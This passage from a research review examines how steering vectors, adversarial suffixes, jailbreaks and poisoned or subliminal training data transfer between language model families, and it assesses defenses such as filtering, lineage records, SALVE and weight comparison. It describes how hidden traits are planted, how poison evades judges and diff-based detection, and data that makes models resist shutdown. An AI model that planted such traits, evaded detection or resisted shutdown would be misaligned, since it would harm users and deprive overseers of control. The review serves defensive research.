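| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Shi and colleagues' calibrated comparisons, larger LLaMA-1 models agreed less with vision models, while larger Pythia models agreed more. This difference seems implausible, but the trend kept its direction in all four families when they fixed the layer in advance, at either the middle or the end of the network. The question of global convergence remains open. The evidence on both sides is thin, since the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons had only three model sizes each, and three scores would rise steadily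 with size by chance one time in six.

The neighborhood trend is also less secure than it first appeared. The original study clipped extreme activations before comparing them. Without clipping, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer reversed for both measures, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbor overlap.

Neighbor overlap also depends on how many inputs researchers use. When Shi and colleagues raised the number of images from 256 to 16,384 while still counting ten neighbors, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Relative to chance, however, overlap rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times. The ten closest of 16,384 images are much closer than the ten closest of 256, so agreeing on them requires finer distinctions. Overlap hardly fell between Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, so these closely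 related models share fine distinctions that vision and language models do not.

### Relations and distances

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi and colleagues) also responds to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which separates the question of whether models relate the same inputs from whether they place those inputs at the same distance. *What Converges* argues that earlier work confused this distinction with the one between local and global structure. CKA is global and depends on distances, while neighbor overlap is local and ignores them.

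To compare models globally without comparing distances directly, You et al. used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. It rose with model capability much as neighbor overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. They concluded that agreement about which inputs are related extends beyond local neighborhoods.

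A spanning tree, however, always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links the two models' trees shared. The new score therefore mostly repeats a neighbor score with k = 1, which explains the very high correlation.

The result on distances is harder to dismiss. You and colleagues weighted each shared link or neighbor by

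exp(−|log(d_A / d_B)| / τ),

where d_A and d_B are its rescaled distances in the two models and a smaller τ demands closer agreement. Distances that differ by 10% get a weight of about 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. The average scores fell to 35 to 39% of their unweighted values at τ = 0.1 and below 6% at τ = 0.01. The drop at τ = 0.1 is roughly what mismatches of 10% would produce, so the distances were not wildly different. But as You and colleagues demanded closer agreement, larger models also lost their advantage, which is stronger evidence against convergence on exact distances.

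More training data would not necessarily fix this. Shi and colleagues trained small linear networks to compress and reconstruct their input. If the compressed activations are stretched and the next set of weights undoes the stretch, the output stays the same, so the task does not determine the distances between activations. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of networks agreed on neighbors, distances or CKA at any finite amount of data. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably with about 4,000 or more examples. Image classifiers trained on 250,000 images, however, agreed on neighbors even without weight decay.

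### Untrained models and unused information

Most of these studies compare image models with language models, but behavior-shaping artifacts mostly move between language models. Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models with each other in *Convergence Without Understanding*, running 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 reasoning problems, with two larger models as a further check.

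Versions of the 14 models with random, untrained weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the trained versions. Usama and Chang did not subtract a chance level, so width could have inflated the untrained models' CKA. But neighbor overlap was also higher for the untrained models (0.592) than for the trained ones (0.435), and chance would give less than 0.01 with five neighbors among 800 problems. So the untrained models did group the problems alike, presumably because their similar architectures process the same text in similar ways.

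Training had made the models less alike. This does not refute Huh and colleagues, who claim that capable models are more alike than weak ones, not that trained models are more alike than untrained ones. But it does show that a high similarity score need not reflect anything the models have learned, since the untrained models scored higher despite having no refusals to break or preferences to pass on.

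Similarity also varied across the layers of the trained models. Usama and Chang divided each network at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode questions similarly but produce answers differently. An artifact that acts on the later layers might transfer less well, though a low CKA does not rule out a useful map between two models' activations. CKA mostly reflects the directions in which activations vary most, and a direction for refusal could account for only a small part of the total variation.

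Shared information may not affect what a model does. A classifier trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct was right 66% of the time on another model, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When Usama and Chang removed the relevant directions from a model's activations, only 1.5 to 5.5% of its answers changed. Because the classifier's gain over guessing was only about three points, the experiment shows more about this particular signal than about convergence in general.

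Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on philosophy to argue that what an internal state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. Suppose a system enters the same state when it sees a dog and when it sees a horse in poor light. Correlations between inputs and activations cannot explain why the state represents a dog and not "a dog or a badly lit horse", and CKA and neighbor overlap measure only patterns of this kind. Use also matters when transferring an artifact. Two models may group harmful requests alike, but a steering vector for refusal works only if the target's later layers use that direction to decide whether to refuse.

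### Shared features along different axes

Models could agree on neighbors but not on distances or axes if they detect the same features and store them differently. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that a model's activations for an input x are

f(x) = A(z ⊙ s) + noise.

The list z has a 1 for each attribute that x has and a 0 for each one it lacks, and it is the same for every model. The list s gives the strength of each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of A are the directions that represent the attributes. Both s and A differ between models.

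Cats and dogs share attributes such as being animals and pets. One model might represent "animal" along its first axis and another along its fiftieth, but cats end up near dogs in both. The exact distance depends on how strongly each model weights each attribute. Bangachev and colleagues prove that when the noise is small and the directions representing attributes are nearly at right angles to each other, the number of shared attributes largely determines which inputs are represented near a given input.

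They tested the idea with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. These combinations typically agreed more across models than the original activations did. Common words also had more similar representations across models than rare words did, as expected if more training examples reduce the noise.

This account would fit Phantom Transfer, since the same text could push several models toward the same sentiment even if each model stored the relevant associations along its own directions. But Bangachev and colleagues did not study fine-tuning, so this is only a plausible extension of their model.

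### What each artifact needs

The table compares what the source and target models need to have in common for each artifact with how far it has transferred.

| Artifact | What the models need to share | Observed transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw steering vectors and soft prompts | The same coordinates | Mostly between close relatives |
| Steering vectors moved through a fitted map | The same concept, in a place a linear map can find | Often between families, if the fitting texts cover the concept |
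| Optimized prompts | Similar responses to ordinary instructions | Between families, but unevenly |
| Adversarial suffixes | Similar responses to an unnatural string | Strong on some older models, rare on recent proprietary ones |
| Poisoned data with visible content | The ability to learn the behavior shown | Between families |
| Number lists | The same links between numbers and a trait | Strong within one base model, usually very weak otherwise |
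| Teacher probabilities | Overlapping vocabularies | Strong between many small models |
| Selected preference pairs | Similar rankings of answers under a trait prompt | Between several families |
| Phantom Transfer | The same associations between wording and topics | Between families, depending on the target |

CKA and neighbor overlap are most relevant to the fitted maps. They provide little evidence about suffixes, because researchers compute them on ordinary text or images, and a gibberish suffix is very different from either. Two models could group all normal questions the same way and still respond differently to the suffix.

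Poison that is visible in the training data doesn't need shared representations to transfer between models. Transfer through number lists, however, depends on a steering vector's side effects, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that these differ between Qwen and OLMo.

Neighbor overlap comes closest to measuring the associations that Phantom Transfer relies on, but the studies above computed neighbors among captions, photographs and exam questions. None tested whether two language models associate the same colors or phrasings with Catholicism.

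### Whether a similarity score predicts transfer

Several groups have tested this directly for attacks on refusals. In Gupta and colleagues' soft-prompt experiments, shared coordinates predicted transfer better than CKA did. Angell and colleagues found that neighbor overlap predicted which jailbreaks would transfer but not how many.

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) measured how often GCG suffixes made on one model worked on others, and compared these success rates with four similarity scores. It sorted about a dozen models into three groups: Mistral, Llama and one labeled "Eastern". Within a group, suffixes transferred better between more similar models, with rank correlations from 0.57 to 0.91, and CKA had the highest. Between groups, the relationship reversed for all four scores, with correlations from −0.30 to −0.69.

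Between families, higher similarity went with less transfer, possibly because some targets are easy to break with almost any suffix, whatever their similarity to the source. This negative result matters more for cross-family transfer than the positive one the paper emphasizes. Another reason for caution about the strong correlations within groups is that they exclude outliers.

Wertheizer and colleagues also trained five models to have lower CKA with another model on harmful requests. Transferred suffixes then succeeded at most 1.1% of the time, and on Mistral the rate fell from 36% to 1.1%. This result doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, because the training also pushed the models' activations toward refusal, which would protect them anyway. Lowering CKA alone also cut the success rate to near zero, but at that strength it damaged ordinary answers too, so the attacks may have failed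 because the models could no longer write useful instructions for a crime.

For poisoned data, nobody appears to have tested whether a representational similarity score predicts transfer between models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examines a related question, transfer between traits within one model. It reports that when a Qwen teacher with a favorite color writes number lists, a student trained on them may also come to favor related colors, and that this spillover correlates with the similarity between the number lists for the two colors.

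*Pick Your Poison* (2026) takes ten sets of backdoor examples, chosen to work well in the original experiments, and tests them unchanged on nine new models. For backdoors that caused refusal or compliance, many of these sets worked better than random ones across the new models, while results for a third type, called "command", were mixed. The paper also correlates how strongly the same ten random sets affected different models. This shows whether two models are vulnerable to the same poison, but not whether similar activations are the reason.

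Similarity to the teacher cannot be the only factor in Phantom Transfer, because Gemma 3's data had a larger average effect on both GPT-4.1 models than on Gemma 3 itself. A proper test would train students from many base models on the same poisoned data, with several seeds and a control for each. It would check whether similarity to the teacher predicts the gains after allowing for how readily each student learns from other teachers.

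## What cross-family transfer means for containing data poisoning

Nobody can yet predict from two models' activations how much poisoning will transfer between them, so developers who use other people's data need other safeguards. Suppose an attacker tells a teacher model to favor a politician, has it write 20,000 training examples, and publishes them under a harmless title. A developer filters the examples, trains a chatbot on them and releases it. Other developers then train models on the same examples, on the chatbot's answers, or starting from the chatbot's weights. Any of these steps may involve a change of model family, and how much that change limits the poisoning depends on how the attacker hid the trait.

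### From the teacher to the first student

Filtering is the developer's first chance to stop the poison. A judge model can catch visible poison from any model family if it knows what to look for. Draganov and colleagues gave judges a description of each attack. One judge removed every example from a dataset about Israeli dishes, which other researchers had built to slant a model's politics. A filter for unusual words removed none of them. Another judge removed all 1,035 examples of a code hidden in multiple-choice answers and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. But a judge given the same kind of description flagged less than 6% of Phantom Transfer's answers.

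Number lists contain no meaningful text for a judge to assess, although a developer might find them suspicious as training data for a chatbot. Other kinds of data can also carry the hidden signal. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) transferred animal preferences through seven other tasks unrelated to animals.

Whatever passes the filter reaches training. The table summarizes how three ways of bringing in another family affect each kind of poison.

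| Measure | Overt poison | Number lists | Ordinary-looking text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a student from another family | Little protection | Stops most of the effect | Unreliable, and sometimes strengthens the effect |
| Rewrite the data with another family's model | Probably keeps the behavior, but may delete an odd trigger | Rewording the requests stops most of the effect, even within one family | Removes about a third of the effect |
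| Mix in answers from another family's teacher | Little protection from a backdoor if enough poisoned examples remain | Stops most of the effect | Weakens some traits but leaves others strong |

Switching model families is therefore most useful against poisoned number lists, which developers are least likely to use by accident. It is unreliable against poisoned ordinary text. Gemma 3's poisoned answers worked better on average on two GPT models than on Gemma 3 itself.

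Rewriting also makes the rewriting model a second teacher. If it has its own hidden trait and shares a base model with the student, the cleaned data could carry that trait instead.

Mixing teachers depends on the teachers not sharing the trait. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) proposes a related defense that uses several teachers. According to Egan and colleagues, the method combines models' predictions as they generate text, so that a trait present in only a minority of the datasets does not appear in the output. Individual students can still learn the trait, and the method would fail if most of the datasets came from the same poisoned source.

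### When many developers reuse the data

A developer who fine-tunes the chatbot's released weights stays in the same family and starts with a model that already has the trait, but if a developer trains a different model on the chatbot's answers, the trait has to transfer again. If the trait crosses into a new family through ordinary text, it might then spread within that family even through lists of numbers. None of the experiments described so far tracks a trait through both steps.

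Even a small effect can do a lot of harm if enough developers reuse the data. Suppose the data raises the rate of slanted answers by 60 percentage points in the teacher's family, and other families retain 5% of that gain, or 3 points. If users ask each product 100,000 relevant questions a month, one product from the teacher's family gives 60,000 extra slanted answers, while 200 products from other families give 3,000 each, or 600,000 in total. A developer using a model from another family would expect only three extra slanted answers in 100 test questions, too few to distinguish from chance.

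The same average could also come from a few severe cases. If 190 of the 200 products did not change and ten gained the full 60 points, the average would still be 3. Someone who tested three products at random would miss all ten affected ones about 86% of the time. The Phantom Transfer results suggest that such uneven outcomes are realistic.

### Lineage records

Draganov and colleagues recommend tracking where data came from, as well as auditing the data and the trained model, but they did not test how much the tracking would help. A useful record would name the model that wrote each part of a dataset, any model that rewrote it, and the base model of each. It would also list the models trained on the data.

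Such a record would show whether a teacher and student share a base model, which isn't always clear from product names, as with Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5. A defender could also use it to identify which model to ask for clean answers to compare with the suspect ones. Jürß and Liò's method worked much better with clean answers from the same teacher than with clean answers from other models. If someone discovered the poison later, the record would show which developers to warn.

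The record should identify the exact weights, for example by a checksum, because a description of the training is not enough. Tang and colleagues found that transfer weakened between a Pythia model and their retrained copy of it.

Records do not detect poison, and an attacker can falsify them. Methods for inferring a model's parent or teacher from its behavior could expose some false entries, but they need candidate models to compare and often need access to those models' probabilities.

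### Test-training small models

A developer can also train a few small models on the data and see what changes. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) ran the largest relevant experiment in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They searched automatically for sets of about 150 questions and answers that look like ordinary training data but give a model an unrelated behavior, such as resisting shutdown or answering as if it lived in the 19th century. Some of the sets came from versions of Phantom Transfer and logit-linear selection. Of 9,119 candidate sets, 6,575 produced the intended behavior in Qwen3 1.7B.

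The researchers then trained two small Llama models and three larger Qwen models on every set. In 72% of cases, the behavior became significantly more common in all five models. More than 90% of the sets affected the Llama models, while 82% affected the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. So in this experiment, moving to a small model from another family weakened transfer less than moving to a much larger model in the same family.

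These figures probably overstate how often the intended trait transferred. Ye and colleagues compared each trained model with its untrained version, not with a control model trained on ordinary examples. Most sets also caused more than one behavior. In a sample of 64 sets, about two thirds made the model more likely to resist shutdown. The researchers attribute this to training making the model more willing to engage with such questions instead of giving stock refusals. Many effects were small, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training.

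Test-training is also less reliable when a set's behavior is hard to guess from its text, which is when testing is most needed. When three language models all failed to guess the behavior, the set affected all five test models only 53% of the time, compared with 84% when they guessed correctly.

A developer needs to know whether data that leaves small models unchanged is safe for a large one. Ye and colleagues' results cannot answer that, because they kept only sets that had already worked on a small model. There are several reasons to expect false reassurance:

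- **Family.** A developer who tested the pro-Reagan data only on Gemma 4 would see little effect, but Qwen3 named Reagan almost every time.
- **Size.** In Draganov and colleagues' tests with public figures, the average gain was about twice as large for the largest Gemma 3 model as for the smallest.
- **Training method.** Hu and colleagues trained two Llama models on number lists from teachers with a favorite animal, and neither changed much. The preference appeared when they added 16 random tokens to the system prompt during training and testing, or trained only the model's embeddings.

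A test model can also be a poor learner, as Tang and colleagues found when they varied teachers and students separately. A developer should therefore check that each test model can learn a known trait from similar data. Passing that check does not guarantee that the model will learn a different trait. Qwen3 would pass a check that used the Reagan data, yet it learned far less from the pro-Catholic data. Also testing with the intended student's own base model and training settings would reduce this uncertainty, but it would be more expensive.

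### Recovering the hidden trait as a prompt

Test-training reveals a trait only if someone asks the right questions afterwards. Hu and colleagues developed SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), which does not require guessing the trait. It searches for a system prompt that makes the suspect data more probable, in the hope that this prompt will describe the instructions the teacher model was given.

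Suppose a model wrote answers y to requests x under a hidden system prompt s\*. Let L(s) be the average of −log p(y | x, s), the loss when the same model predicts those answers under some other prompt s. Then

L(s) = L(s\*) + average over x of KL(p(· | x, s\*) ‖ p(· | x, s)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero only when they are identical, so no prompt can predict the answers better than the one that produced them. The proof assumes unlimited data, answers sampled from the model's full probabilities, and no filtering. Real datasets are finite, and poisoned ones have usually been filtered, so the proof is a reason to try the search but does not guarantee that it will succeed.

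Searching directly through all possible prompts is too hard, so SALVE works in three steps:

1. It keeps the model's weights fixed and optimizes a soft prompt of 128 vectors, in the place of the system prompt, to lower the loss on the suspect data.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which often turns the vectors into readable text.
3. It builds the final prompt one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it samples 16 possible next sentences for each of four partial prompts, measures the loss of all 64 results on 256 training examples, and keeps the best four. It returns the prompt with the lowest loss from any round.

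Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number lists from Qwen2.5 7B teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal. The recovered prompt named the animal in 18 of the 20 runs. One described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". The average loss was 0.523 with no system prompt and 0.410 with the true prompts. The recovered prompts brought it to 0.437, closing about three quarters of that gap.

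Seven other prompt-search methods, including GCG, which is used to find adversarial suffixes, never found a prompt that named the animal. Most of the success seems to come from the soft prompt. LARGO, an earlier method that also puts a soft prompt into words, found a prompt that named the animal in 17 runs, and sampling many complete prompts and keeping the best did so in 18.

SALVE needs the suspect data and a model whose weights the user can access. In the number experiments, that model was the teacher, which had written the lists. A defender who did not know the teacher could try several candidates. One run took about 1.5 hours on an A100, a data-center processor, so four runs on each of five models of the same size would take about 30 processor-hours.

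SALVE can reveal a trait that test-training misses. It recovered the animal from number lists that barely changed the Llama students. When the researchers diluted the Qwen lists with unbiased numbers, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same proportion of biased numbers at which students began to prefer it.

The search did much worse when the teacher got its preference from a steering vector instead of a system prompt, naming the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36 runs, it tried a prompt that named the animal but selected a different prompt that fitted the data better.

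SALVE also worked across families on preference data. Hu and colleagues applied it to pairs that an OLMo 2 teacher had selected for sycophancy or misalignment, using five models from several families and three runs for each. A language model read each recovered prompt and made five predictions about how training on the data would change a model. A second language model checked whether any prediction matched the selected trait, and the researchers repeated this ten times for each prompt.

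For sycophancy, 10 of the 15 prompts led to a correct prediction at least six times out of ten, and every model produced at least one such prompt. The other five did so at most once. One of those five was a request for mean answers, so a defender who ran SALVE only once might have looked for the wrong problem. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs were almost always generic, which suggests that SALVE rarely raises false alarms about these two traits.

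Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to carry a hidden effect or a coded attack, and they report no test on Phantom Transfer. A single prompt may describe only the strongest pattern in a dataset. If that pattern in Phantom Transfer's data is the brevity of the answers, SALVE could return an instruction to be concise and miss the politician.

### Comparing a model before and after training

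A developer who reuses a released model may never see its training data, but Minder and colleagues' method for guessing the purpose of fine-tuning needs only the weights from before and after. They ran both versions of the model on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated this difference into related words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write. GPT-5 then guessed the purpose of the fine-tuning from these words and the model's writing, along with up to five test prompts.

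GPT-5 identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of 33 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. When it could only question the models, it succeeded for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Twenty of the models had learned false facts, six had learned harmful advice and six had learned a word game. The last was a Qwen model trained on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, and GPT-5 identified that preference without sending the Qwen model any prompts.

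Mixing in ordinary data can hide these traces. In tests on models trained on false facts, adding a tenth as much unrelated text made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of both, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify even the broad topic. An attacker whose poison made up a small part of a large dataset might therefore escape detection. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how readable the traces are also depends on the training method, how the researchers made the data, and which earlier model they compare against.

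The comparison can sometimes work without the model's immediate predecessor. Minder and colleagues got similar results for ten models that had learned false facts when they compared each with its original pretrained model. A developer who knows only the pretrained model could therefore still try the method.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) proposes detecting backdoors by comparing a suspect model with a public one assumed to be clean. The method trains on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which need not contain the trigger, but it depends on having a trustworthy public model.

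Comparing weights directly is less informative. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) found that poisoned and clean fine-tuning changed a model's weights in nearly the same pattern.

Egan and colleagues get more information from weights by training the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. They assume that a hidden trait changes the weights by a similar amount every time, while the changes from useful skills vary with the task. Their method, STIFLE, divides the average change in each direction by how much that change varies. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along the trait's direction and by 9, 3 and 3 along a skill's direction. Because these two sets of changes are uncorrelated, each direction's score is its average divided by its variance. The trait scores 1/0.0067, or about 150, and the skill scores 5/8, or about 0.6, even though the trait's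 average change is smaller.

The user then exaggerates the weight change in the highest-scoring direction and watches what the model starts to mention. In tests on Qwen2.5 7B, this revealed animal preferences without a list of possible traits, and removing the direction suppressed them with little loss of skill. But STIFLE always returns some direction, even if the model has no hidden trait. It could also pick out a harmless habit that the teacher shows in every task, such as terse writing. Egan and colleagues tested it only with a teacher and student that shared a base model.

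### Analyzing what the training data encourages

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) examine preference data before training. They use a sparse autoencoder to break a model's activations into recognizable features, then find groups of features that are more active in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. Training should strengthen those features. The method requires the preference data and access to the activations of a model that has a trained autoencoder.

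In a test with Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, an open preference dataset, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how the feature groups changed after training. They also correctly indicated that the data would weaken refusals. A second analysis, of particular kinds of request, explained 58% and found more specific problems, such as sycophancy in answers about physics.

Bhalla and colleagues also planted visible traits, such as a habit of mentioning goblins, in 5% of the training data. Four ways of blocking an unwanted concept during training all reduced these traits, although deleting individual tokens worked less well for broad traits such as cheerfulness. The researchers knew which traits to block, and the chosen answers displayed them, so the experiment provides little evidence about hidden poison.

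Asking a language model to read the data requires the least access. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), GPT-5 reads 100 to 200 examples from a dataset of 1,000 and reports any risky patterns. The method uses the same report for every target model, which suits overt poison but cannot explain why Gemma 4 and Qwen3 responded so differently to the same data. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) instead defines the task as predicting how a dataset will affect a particular model, using both the data and the untrained model.

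People may not do much better than automated readers. In Ye and colleagues' study, 21 machine-learning researchers read datasets and chose one of eight behaviors for each. Most datasets caused several of these behaviors, so guessing would name one of them 50% of the time, and the researchers did so 63% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, but it often got credit for answering "resisting shutdown", which many datasets caused. It named the behavior that the dataset was designed to produce in 57% of trials, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for guessing.

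Draganov and colleagues suggest defending against Phantom Transfer by comparing activations and by analyzing the concepts in training data, but they tested neither method on their own poisoned data.
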